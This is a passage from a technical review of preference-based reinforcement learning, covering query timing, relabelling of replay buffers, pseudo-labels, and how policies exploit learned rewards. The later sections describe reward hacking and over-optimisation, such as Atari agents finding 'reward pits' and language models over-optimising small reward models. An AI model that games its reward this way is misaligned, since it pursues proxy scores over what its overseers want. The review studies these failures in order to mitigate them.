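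A fixed schedule does not account for such differences. Lee and colleagues suggest adjusting the number of queries during training. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' method already works somewhat like this, because it waits to ask until the stored pairs would add enough information. In their theory, the number of batches grows with the logarithm of training time, as does the number of labels in Christiano and colleagues' robot schedule. The resemblance is loose, since batches can differ in size and the theory assumes a linear reward, but it suggests that asking less often over time is reasonable when the reward has a limited number of unknowns and early answers settle many of them.

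Research on ordinary curricula also does not show how the order of questions affects what a reward model learns. Kim and Choi's curriculum is a sequence of different users' reward models, so shuffling it would test only whether a policy benefits from training on finished rewards in a particular order.

A direct test would hold the labels fixed and change only when the reward model receives them. An experimenter could record the clips and answers from one training run, say ten sessions of 100 queries, and replay them to new agents. One group would receive the answers in the original order, and another would receive them shuffled, in sessions of the same size and at the same times. A third would receive all of them before training, which would show how much early information helps. Every reward model would have to keep all its labels, since otherwise changing the order would also change which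 labels were discarded.

The new agents would learn from clips of another agent, so the labels would match their behaviour less closely than in a live run. Keeping the original order should make this mismatch smaller, because most agents are clumsy at first and more skilled later. If order matters, this may be much of the reason. Comparing the original-order group with agents that ask their own questions would show how much is lost by learning from another agent's clips.

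The experiment would need more runs than is usual in this field. If returns vary as much as PEBBLE's did on Walker-walk, it would need about 40 runs per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 100 points. The recorded answers could still come from people, since replaying them would take only computing time.

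## Relabelling stored experience when the reward model changes

Raters' early answers can keep influencing an off-policy agent long after the reward model has changed, because the agent trains on a replay buffer that stores rewards based on those answers. Unless the program updates the stored rewards, most of them come from reward models that later answers have already corrected.

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in PEBBLE and most of its successors, trains two kinds of network. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. For each stored step, the critic trains towards the target

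$$y = r + \gamma\, \bar Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the stored reward, $s'$ the next state, $a'$ the action the policy would take there, and $\bar Q$ a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. (The full formula also rewards the policy for varying its actions.)

Suppose the buffer holds the same action in the same state 16 times. Fifteen copies have a reward of 0.8 from an old reward model, and the newest has a reward of −0.4 from the current model. The critic minimises squared error, so it learns the average, 0.725, and the new reward has almost no effect.

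On-policy algorithms avoid this problem by discarding old experience, at the cost of needing much more of it.

### PEBBLE's remedy

PEBBLE keeps the experience and replaces the rewards. After each feedback session, training continues in four steps:

1. The reward model trains on random batches of all the answers so far.
2. The program runs every step in the replay buffer through the new model and overwrites its reward.
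3. The agent goes on acting, and the program stores each new step with a reward from the current model.
4. The critic and the policy train on random samples from the buffer until the next session.

Step 2 needs no rater and no further interaction with the environment. It doesn't change the raters' answers or the states and actions in the buffer.

Relabelling improved performance in Lee and colleagues' Quadruped-walk experiment, even without pre-exploration. The answers came in 20 sessions, 20,000 steps apart, so without relabelling the buffer would end up with rewards from about 20 different models. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent coping better with changes in its reward model.

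That result comes from one task and compares relabelling only with leaving the old rewards in place. A comparison with an agent that discards old experience would show how much of the gain comes from removing wrong rewards and how much from reusing old behaviour. Most later methods were tested only with relabelling, so their results provide little evidence about its effect.

### One answer and 20,000 stored steps

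In the robot example from the earlier sections, a single answer from a rater can change the reward on many stored steps. The reward model has a correct weight of 1 on distance and a leftover weight of +0.5 on each step the robot spends upside down. The robot is upside down in 20,000 of the buffer's 200,000 steps.

A rater now compares two clips. In the first, the robot moves 10 upright. In the second, it moves 8 and spends ten steps upside down. The rater picks the first. Suppose refitting lowers the second weight to −0.5. Relabelling then lowers the reward by 1 on all 20,000 upside-down steps, although the rater saw only ten of them. The critic can learn from all 20,000 without the robot turning over again.

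Errors spread in the same way. Suppose the robot's body was also close to the ground during those ten steps, and the model has a weight for that too, starting at 0. The answer doesn't show which feature the rater disliked. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, because the two features take the same values in the clips. The weight on time upside down falls from +0.5 to 0, and the weight on a low body from 0 to −0.5. This fits the answer exactly as well as before.

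| Steps in the buffer | Number | Change if one weight moves | Change if both weights move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down, body low | 20,000 | −1 | −1 |
| Upright, crouching | 40,000 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Upright, standing or walking | 140,000 | 0 | 0 |

If both weights change, relabelling corrects 20,000 rewards and makes 40,000 less accurate. The true reward has no penalty for crouching, which no rater has ever complained about, and a robot probably has to crouch to get up.

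A neural network reward model has no such simple features, so it is harder to predict how a rater's answer will change the rewards the model assigns to other behaviour. Relabelling applies the model to the whole buffer, including any experience the labels don't cover.

Errors of this kind also don't average out, because the model makes the same mistake on every crouching step. Drawing more samples from the buffer only makes the critic fit the mistake more closely. But relabelling also makes the mistake easy to undo. If a later answer shows that crouching is harmless, the next refit can correct all 40,000 rewards at once. Without relabelling, the wrong rewards would stay in the buffer until new experience replaced them.

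### The critic catches up later

Relabelling changes the stored rewards immediately, but the critic's estimates still reflect the old rewards and change only as the critic trains on the new ones. The policy, in turn, changes only as the critic's estimates do.

PEBBLE's published settings allow a rough calculation of the delay. In the case where only one weight changes, the learned reward for a robot lying motionless upside down falls from +0.5 to −0.5 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct value of staying there forever falls from 50 to −50.

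The target for the critic uses the slow copy $\bar Q$, which moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the critic at every second update. Even if the critic matched its targets perfectly, it would differ from the copy by only 1 per cent of the remaining error, since the rest of each target comes from the copy itself. Each move therefore removes a fraction

$$0.005 \times (1 - 0.99) = 0.00005$$

of the error. With one update per time step, there are 10,000 such moves between sessions 20,000 steps apart, and they remove about 39 per cent of it. When the next session begins, the critic still puts the value of staying upside down at about +10 instead of −50.

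This is close to a worst case, because the change in reward applies at every future step. The critic absorbs changes that affect only a few steps much faster. The policy also needs only the right ranking of actions, and the immediate reward in the critic's target changes as soon as the experience is relabelled. The robot may well learn to get up long before the critic's values are accurate. The calculation still shows that 20,000 steps can be too few for the critic to absorb a large change.

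A slow critic could also waste queries. If the policy still turns the robot over at the next session, raters will see more clips of it upside down and may answer questions about a problem that the reward model no longer has. Hejna and Sadigh let the policy train longer between sessions with human raters, which should reduce this waste but make corrections slower.

### Training more on recent experience

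*Hybrid experience replay*, from *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changes which stored steps the critic trains on. While feedback continues, half of each training batch comes from the whole buffer and half from recent trajectories, usually the latest ten. It is used with on-policy selection, so the critic trains most on the kind of behaviour raters have just judged.

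Ten trajectories of 1,000 steps each make up 5 per cent of a 200,000-step buffer. In a batch of 1,024 steps, uniform sampling draws about 51 from these trajectories, while hybrid replay draws about 538.

Hu and colleagues varied the share of experience drawn from recent trajectories in locomotion tasks. Performance fell when they reduced this share from 50 per cent to zero, but stayed about the same when they raised it to 80 per cent. Some emphasis on recent trajectories therefore helps, but the exact share seems not to matter much.

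They also added hybrid replay to PEBBLE without changing the queries, which slightly improved performance on some tasks. They suggest that training on recent experience may be useful in itself. If so, part of the benefit doesn't depend on raters' answers. Adding hybrid replay to an agent trained on the true reward would show how large that part is.

We can only infer whether hybrid replay shortens the delay in the critic. The argument for it is about the critic's accuracy, which should be highest in the states the policy visits because recent answers have made the reward model accurate there. Updating the critic more often in those states should also help it learn new rewards sooner. But hybrid replay doesn't speed up the slow copy, and it roughly halves the number of updates on older experience. If the current policy is exploiting an error in the reward model, the critic will also learn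 the inflated rewards faster. On-policy selection offers some protection because raters are likely to see the behaviour at the next session, but only until the feedback budget runs out.

### Resetting the reward model and critic together

PoLiCER, the method of Heo and colleagues, deals with overestimated values more drastically, by resetting both its reward model and its critic. It uses the critic's outputs to decide what to reset.

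Resetting both the reward model and the critic makes sense because a new critic would learn the same inflated values again if it trained on rewards from the same overfitted model. Replacing only the reward model would correct the stored rewards, but the old critic would take time to adjust, as in the calculation above. A reset can keep the raters' answers and the agent's experience, so the new networks have plenty to learn from.

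A reset also discards accurate estimates, and the policy may get worse while the critic relearns them. Using the critic's outputs to decide when to reset could limit this harm, provided that they distinguish overestimates from accurate high values.

PoLiCER's lead over earlier methods reflects both the resets and its rule for choosing queries, so it does not show how much the resets contribute. Hejna and Sadigh's comparison of reward models with and without resets is suggestive, but those models also differed in other ways.

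### Treating confident predictions as answers

Relabelling uses the reward model's predictions to train the critic. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, also use them to train the reward model. The program draws pairs of segments that no rater has judged and predicts which one a rater would prefer. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold $c$, it treats the prediction as an answer, called a *pseudo-label*. The loss for a batch becomes

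$$L = L_{\text{rater}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{pseudo}},$$

where $L_{\text{pseudo}}$ covers only the pairs above the threshold and $\lambda$, set to 1, is its weight. Each batch contains four unjudged pairs for every judged one, because many fall below the threshold. The program recomputes the pseudo-labels at every training step, so they can change when the model does.

SURF's threshold is 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6 between the two summed rewards, and 0.999 a gap of 6.9. Training on a pair that the model already predicts at 0.99 barely changes the model, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of only 0.01. But SURF makes the prediction on two 60-step clips, then trains on a 45- to 55-step crop of each. If the gap is 5 for the full clips and 2 for the cropped ones, the magnitude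 rises to 0.12. This should make the model use evidence of good behaviour from throughout a clip instead of relying on a few steps.

With 400 queries on Window Open, a robot-arm task, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward. Park and colleagues point out that PEBBLE needed 2,500 queries for comparable performance. This sixfold saving probably overstates SURF's advantage, because the PEBBLE figure comes from Lee and colleagues' experiments, which used only ten-step clips on this task. Park and colleagues' own runs are a better guide. They gave PEBBLE 50-step clips and the same number of queries as SURF, and SURF still did much better.

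On Walker-walk with 100 queries, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and using both worked best. The gains were largest with 50 or 100 queries and smaller with 200 or 400. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance, and using seven unjudged pairs per judged one reduced it slightly. Park and colleagues suspect that using this many unjudged pairs made the model overfit to them.

Other researchers have had less success with SURF. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, it beat PEBBLE in nine of 15 combinations of task and budget, including all three on Walker-walk. It did worse on all three robot-arm tasks. On Door-open, for example, its success rate was 50 per cent, against PEBBLE's 80. Hu and colleagues were testing a competing method, and the robot-arm results are weak evidence because their standard deviations were around 40 points over five runs.

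The upside-down robot example suggests how pseudo-labels could go wrong. With a leftover weight of +0.5, the model assigns a probability of 0.953 to moving 8 with ten steps upside down being preferred over moving 10 upright. A threshold of 0.95 would turn this error into a pseudo-label, while 0.99 would exclude it. But if the robot spends 20 steps upside down, the probability rises to 0.9997, which passes even the strictest threshold. A confidence threshold excludes pairs with small predicted reward gaps, but it doesn't exclude pairs for which the model wrongly predicts a large gap.

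One contrary answer from a rater would easily outweigh such a pseudo-label, because the push from a surprising answer is nearly 1. The greater danger is that raters will not be asked about the pairs that would reveal the error. Pseudo-labels make predictions more confident, so if all the models in an ensemble share the error, disagreement sampling becomes even less likely to select those pairs. This is an inference from how the two rules work. Park and colleagues used disagreement sampling in all their experiments but did not measure this effect.

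### Learning from what happens next

Experience that raters have not judged also shows what happened after each action, and this information does not depend on the reward model. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) presents REED, a method that uses this information to shape the reward model's internal representation.

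The network first encodes a state and an action as a list of numbers. A small extra network then predicts from this list how the reward model will encode the next state. Before each feedback session, both train on all the transitions in the buffer. A single linear layer on top of the encoding then learns the reward from raters' answers. Actions with similar consequences should get similar encodings, so an answer about one also affects the reward for the others.

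Metcalf and colleagues tried two training objectives. The *distillation* objective maximises the similarity between the predicted and actual encodings. The *contrastive* objective trains the model to pick out the actual next state from among others. The table shows the true reward collected over all of training, as a fraction of that collected by an agent trained on the true reward. Each figure is an average over ten runs with an error-free scripted rater.

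| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
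| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | Collapsed | 0.65 |

REED helped most when answers were scarce. Metcalf and colleagues write that REED performed as well with 50 answers as existing methods did with 500 on the three locomotion tasks. By the measure in the table, this is true against PEBBLE only for the distillation version on Quadruped-walk. They also report that REED reached 65 to 85 per cent on that task with 50 answers, which is inconsistent with the contrastive version's score of 0.31.

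The REED paper also tested whether any additional training task would have helped as much. On Walker-walk from camera images, a task that used altered versions of the images made almost no difference with 50 answers (5.6 per cent of the true-reward agent's performance, against 5.5 for PEBBLE), though it helped a great deal with 1,000. REED did better at both budgets. This supports the idea that information about the consequences of actions, rather than just any extra training, makes up for missing answers.

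The contrastive version also performed well when the rater was unreliable. It averaged 0.68 across tasks, budgets and four scripted raters, two of which gave wrong answers. SURF averaged 0.54 and PEBBLE 0.53.

On the robot-arm tasks, where consecutive observations look very similar, the distillation version often *collapsed*, encoding every state identically, which makes the next encoding trivial to predict. A reward model with such an encoding can't distinguish good behaviour from bad, so relabelling would give every step in the buffer much the same reward. The contrastive version avoids this because its training objective requires it to distinguish between states. Both versions can overfit if the buffer is full of near-identical transitions, so REED also depends on earlier exploration.

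REED adds no artificial answers, so it should be less likely than SURF to reinforce a wrong preference. But predicting what an action leads to does not show whether a rater would like the result. An encoding trained on consequences would probably distinguish a crouching robot from one lying on its back, because their legs affect their movement differently. The rater's one answer would still be consistent with a penalty on either posture, and the rater would need to judge a clip of the robot crouching upright to show which one they meant.

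## How policies exploit the states that labels missed

Relabelling gives every stored step a learned reward, including steps unlike any that a rater has judged. Some of these rewards are too high and others too low, and the two errors affect the policy differently. A policy *exploits* the learned reward when it increases that reward through behaviour that scores poorly under the true reward.

### From an accidental error to a habit

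Exploitation can develop in four steps:

1. The policy improves and reaches states that earlier versions of it did not.
2. Few labels cover these states, so the reward model extrapolates. It overrates some of them and underrates others.
3. Random variation in the policy's actions leads the agent into both kinds. Training makes the overrated behaviour more frequent and the underrated behaviour rarer.
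4. The overrated behaviour fills a growing share of the agent's experience until a rater's answers correct the reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the underlying problem as distribution shift. A reward model that predicts preferences well on the behaviour in its training data may predict them poorly on the behaviour that an optimised policy produces.

A reward model's errors can cause harm even if they average zero. Suppose a robot can walk, which is worth 8, and the reward model values walking correctly. The policy could also adopt any of 100 behaviours that no rater has judged. Each is truly worth 5, but their learned values vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the 100 learned values is typically about 10, so training tends to replace walking with a behaviour worth 5. With only ten such behaviours, the highest learned value would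 typically be about 8.1, barely above walking. An agent that can do more things is therefore more likely to find a behaviour that the reward model greatly overvalues.

Behaviour that the reward model underrates tends to disappear from the clips before raters can correct its reward. Such errors can last throughout training without anyone noticing.

### Questions asked only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their system in which the scripted rater answered every query at the start of training instead of throughout, so later answers could not correct the reward model. This version used the usual 700 labels for the robot tasks, and 5,000 instead of 5,500 for the Atari games.

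These agents performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changes during training, so a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. Maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour.

In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. This is probably because an untrained player loses almost every point, so the early clips show many lost points and very few scored ones. If the reward model has learned −1 for losing a point and 0 for everything else, an endless volley earns 0, which is the most any policy can earn. The volley also earns 0 under the true reward, but winning a game can earn 21.

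The main error here is too low a reward, because the model gives none for scoring. Later queries could have corrected this, because an agent that can return the ball sometimes scores by accident, and a rater would prefer a clip of it scoring to a clip of a volley.

### New agents on frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues tested fully trained reward models in nine games. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run with 6,800 labels and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

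New agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the learned reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

The original agents probably avoided this because the rater's answers had corrected the exploits they found. A new agent takes a different route through the game and can find exploits that the rater's answers never corrected.

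Ibarz and colleagues also point to badly timed rewards. The learned reward generally matched the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25. For example, a model might give its reward slightly before the agent picks up an item. This makes no difference if the agent then picks up the item, but an agent could also collect the early reward repeatedly by approaching the item and backing away.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) examined how the labelled behaviour affects such failures. On the half-cheetah, they kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the agent trained between them. The longest runs totalled 8 million steps. They learned ten rewards for each setting and trained five new agents on each reward.

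Longer training made the original agents better and the new agents worse. In an example from the longest runs, most labelled segments showed behaviour with a high true reward, while in an example from a run of 1 million steps, they covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained mostly on good behaviour overfits to it and gives an untrained agent poor guidance.

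This is strong evidence that both the behaviour in the clips and the number of answers matter. It is weaker evidence of exploitation, because a new agent could fail just from lacking useful guidance on how to start running. The effect also did not appear clearly in the small grid worlds McKinney and colleagues tested.

On-policy selection might have a similar drawback, since it also concentrates labels on the agent's current behavior. McKinney and colleagues chose all their pairs at random, so their experiment does not test this.

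### Reward pits

Raters' answers can also create an exploit. As mentioned earlier, human raters created traps by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring. Ibarz and colleagues call these traps "reward pits".

Suppose, for example, that raters prefer clips of the agent walking towards a door, and the model learns a reward of 1 for each step towards it. No rater has judged steps away from the door, and the model gives them 0. Walking five steps to the door and leaving through it earns a total reward of 5. Stepping back and forth in front of it earns 1 every two steps for as long as the game lasts. Potential shaping, described earlier, avoids this problem because it subtracts about as much reward for a step back as it adds for a step forward.

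Other attempts to help the agent also went wrong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then sometimes benefit from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. More queries would not fix these problems if raters kept answering the same way.

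A scripted rater's answers can lead to a similar failure. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trained an agent to water tomatoes in a grid world where the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, many of them between trajectories that visited different numbers of tomatoes, the reward model rewarded every entry into a tomato's square, and the agent stayed at one tomato. Its performance rose and fell with further answers, even though the program kept collecting comparisons of new behaviour.

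### How continued queries correct an exploit

As a policy exploits an error in the learned reward more often, more of its clips show the exploit, and raters get more chances to prefer something else. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples designed to fool it. During normal training, their agents' scores sometimes fell while the learned reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but these drops were temporary. They found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

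Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi measured this kind of correction over several rounds of feedback in language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), each round has three steps:

1. The language model writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model, standing in for the rater, picks the better one.
2. A much smaller reward model trains on these choices.
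3. The language model trains to maximise the small model's reward.

In the first round, the true score fell below zero when training moved the language model too far from its starting point. The collapse began when the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's responses have changed, reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some gap between learned and true reward remained.

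More labels could explain part of this improvement. However, scores also held up when the reward model trained only on the latest round's labels, and that round had no more labels than the first. This version had four runs instead of the usual eight, but it suggests that labels on the policy's new behaviour help even when their number stays the same.

Keeping the labels from every round worked better still. This result supports keeping all labels, as Ibarz and colleagues did, rather than using a 3,000-label buffer, as Christiano and colleagues did, although the evidence comes from a different kind of task.

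Correcting the reward did not always fix the policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the language model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which after long training left the policy's responses too similar for it to find better ones. Restarting from the original policy each round avoided the problem. The standard preference loop does not restart its policy, but soft actor-critic rewards varied actions, which may make recovery easier.

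### Where continued queries fail

Once the feedback budget runs out, the reward model is effectively frozen while the policy keeps changing. This does not always hurt performance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on finished rewards for more steps than they had used while collecting preferences. Performance stayed the same or improved in simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy, but eventually got worse in a simulation of insulin dosing. They suggest training a new policy for no longer than the policies that helped produce the reward.

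Raters may also miss an exploit because it is rare. In a session of 50 random pairs, a rater sees 100 clips. If one recent clip in ten shows the exploit, the rater will almost certainly see it. The chance falls to 63 per cent if one clip in 100 shows it, and to 10 per cent if one in 1,000 does. Optimisation makes an exploit more common if the agent can repeat it, but some are possible only once in a long episode.

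Other harms don't show in a short clip. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on large joint forces from their robot tasks because a person watching the clips cannot see those forces. In the traffic simulation, a fleet of self-driving cars can raise the average speed by blocking a slip road so nobody else can join the motorway. A two-second clip of the motorway would show traffic flowing well, just as a short clip of the endless Pong volley shows only competent play.

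Even when raters can see what happened, a comparison may not show how much it matters. Ibarz and colleagues note that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air and earns points by bringing up divers. The agent never learned to surface, partly because the labels did not show how much more bringing up divers was worth than shooting enemies.

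Disagreement sampling, as explained earlier, also overlooks errors that all the reward models share.

### Which selection rule would show an exploit first

A rater would see a new exploit sooner under some selection rules than under others. No experiment described here measures this delay directly, but a rough calculation gives an estimate.

Suppose the replay buffer holds 200,000 steps, the exploit appears only in the latest 10,000, and the next session has 50 queries. An answer is most useful when exactly one of the two clips shows the exploit, because the rater can then prefer the one without it. The table gives the expected number of such pairs when half of the recent clips show the exploit and when 99 per cent do.

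| Rule | Half of recent clips | 99% of recent clips |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling from the whole buffer | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| On-policy selection from the latest 10,000 steps | 25 | 1 |
| Disagreement sampling from ten times as many candidates | 0 to 24 | 0 to 47 |
| Current policy against a reference policy without the exploit | 25 | 49.5 |

On-policy selection finds a spreading exploit quickly. Once the exploit dominates the policy's behavior, nearly every pair shows it in both clips, so random clips from the whole buffer provide more contrast. Disagreement sampling could do very well or miss the exploit completely, depending on whether the reward models share the same error.

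Entropy sampling would probably do badly at selecting exploits for raters to compare. If the exploit's predicted reward exceeds the other clip's by 5, the model predicts a 99.3 per cent chance that the rater will prefer the exploit. The entropy of that prediction is 0.04 nats, compared with a maximum of 0.69, so the program would rank the pair near the bottom.

The optimistic rule of Nabail and colleagues should find many exploits early because it favours overrated behaviour, but it might pair two clips of the same exploit. Coverage sampling should help when the exploit is far from earlier behaviour under the method's distance measure.

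A program could ask about an exploit before the agent discovers it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that generates artificial trajectories to maximise the learned reward and asks the user about them. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the method sharply reduced how often the reward model classified neutral or unsafe states as good. Reward models trained with other methods wrongly extrapolated that continuing past the goal was good. The method requires a model of the environment, and users label states directly instead of comparing clips.

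### Varying the queries at a fixed budget

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide some evidence for the value of contrast. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), uses preferences to learn a correction to a flawed, hand-written reward. Each query compares a trajectory from the current policy with one from a reference policy, which might imitate a few demonstrations. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the training loss favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one.

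An artificial example shows why the choice of pairs can matter so much. An agent chooses once among 100 actions. The flawed reward ranks a poor action first and the best action second. The reference policy takes a third action, which is better than the poor one. A single comparison between the poor action and the reference action lowers the poor action's reward enough that the agent picks the best action instead. Under uniform sampling, only one pair in 50 includes the poor action, so the correction takes 50 queries on average.

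Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also give an example in which their method stops too early. Once the agent does better than the reference policy, comparing the two may no longer show that a third option is better still.

The PBRR experiments covered traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering tasks, each with a hand-written reward that agents are known to exploit. Every method received the same number of preferences per round, from 361 to 6,241 depending on the task. A scripted rater, which made some random errors, compared full trajectories, or long segments for insulin. Across nine runs, PBRR did significantly better than every competing method in at least one round on every task except traffic. No competitor did significantly better than PBRR in any round after the first answers.

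In the most relevant comparison, another repair method used PBRR's training loss but chose its queries from the current policy's trajectories, based on ensemble disagreement. With the same number of preferences, this method still learned less efficiently than PBRR on three of the four tasks. The source of the queries therefore seems to matter, although the test had only three runs per method.

The tomato task suggests why. The hand-written reward function also gives the agent reward for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered. When the disagreement method used its usual loss, all the early trajectories went to the sprinkler. The rater preferred the ones that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the corrections raised the reward along that route. The agent kept returning to the same part of the grid and never explored the tomatoes elsewhere.

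PBRR also became less efficient and less stable when half of its queries compared the current policy with itself, although this version eventually did better on the pandemic task. Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one barely affected performance. The reference policy therefore seems to help mainly because it behaves differently from the current policy, even if it performs poorly.

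These results may not carry over to an agent that learns its reward from preferences alone. PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task when it started from a random reward instead of an informative one.

The experiments also measure only the true return, which can be low either because the agent exploits the reward model or because it learns slowly. The comparisons of selection rules in *LEMUR* and by Nabail and colleagues have the same limitation. Wolf and colleagues track both learned and true reward, but they vary how the labels are combined across rounds, not how the program selects queries. None of these experiments from 2025 and 2026 varies only the selection rule under a fixed budget and measures how the gap between learned and true reward grows.

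### Seeking uncertain states or avoiding them

RUNE adds an ensemble's uncertainty about the reward to the reward itself, so the agent visits uncertain states and raters can judge them. Subtracting the uncertainty instead keeps the agent away from states where the reward may be wrong, an approach that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls pessimism.

Suppose three reward models all predict a reward of 5 for a familiar behaviour, but predict 3, 6 and 12 for an unfamiliar one. The policy's choice depends on how the program combines these predictions.

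| Reward used for training | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 7 |
| Mean plus the standard deviation | 5 | 10.7 |
| Lowest prediction | 5 | 3 |
| Mean minus 0.2 times the variance | 5 | 4.2 |

If the unfamiliar behaviour is truly worth 2, the last two rules avoid a mistake. If it is worth 12, they miss an improvement.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that averaging an ensemble's predictions does not prevent exploitation, because one member that overrates a behaviour can raise the average. Using the lowest prediction protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the behaviour, but it can reduce performance. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that subtracting the variance of five reward models' predictions can significantly reduce over-optimisation in language models. This worked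 both when the models were trained with PPO and when several responses were generated and only the one with the highest reward was kept.

Wolf and colleagues tried the lowest-prediction rule on reward models from successive rounds. The rule did not match retraining on all the labels when the reward models were small, but it came close by the fourth round with models about twice as large.

Averaging several reward models can still make exploitation less likely. McKinney and colleagues trained agents in a grid world with an inside room, where they earned reward, and an outside room. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the labels barely covered the outside, and single reward models sometimes gave very high rewards there. Many new agents trained on those models earned almost nothing. With the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. If five models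 make independent errors of the same size, the typical error of their average is 45 per cent of a single model's.

Neither averaging nor a penalty removes an error that all the models share. In the example above, if all three models valued the unfamiliar behaviour at 12, every rule in the table would favour it. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) warns that members of an ensemble may be too alike.

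During preference collection, a penalty also keeps the agent away from uncertain states, so raters get fewer clips of them and the uncertainty remains. A bonus can send the agent to too many uncertain states. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added pre-exploration and a RUNE-style bonus to their disagreement method, but it still did worse than PBRR early in training on all the tasks they compared except traffic. They suspect that exploration helps less when most unfamiliar behaviour is bad. For example, many ways of dosing insulin harm the patient, and trying them reveals little about good treatment.

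In the theory behind OPRIDE, Yang and colleagues use pessimistic value estimates to find policies that could still be the best, then query the two whose values vary most across the plausible reward functions. An agent that is still acting could use uncertainty in both ways at different times, as a bonus while raters are answering and as a penalty after the last query. This timing would suit both purposes, but none of these experiments tests it.
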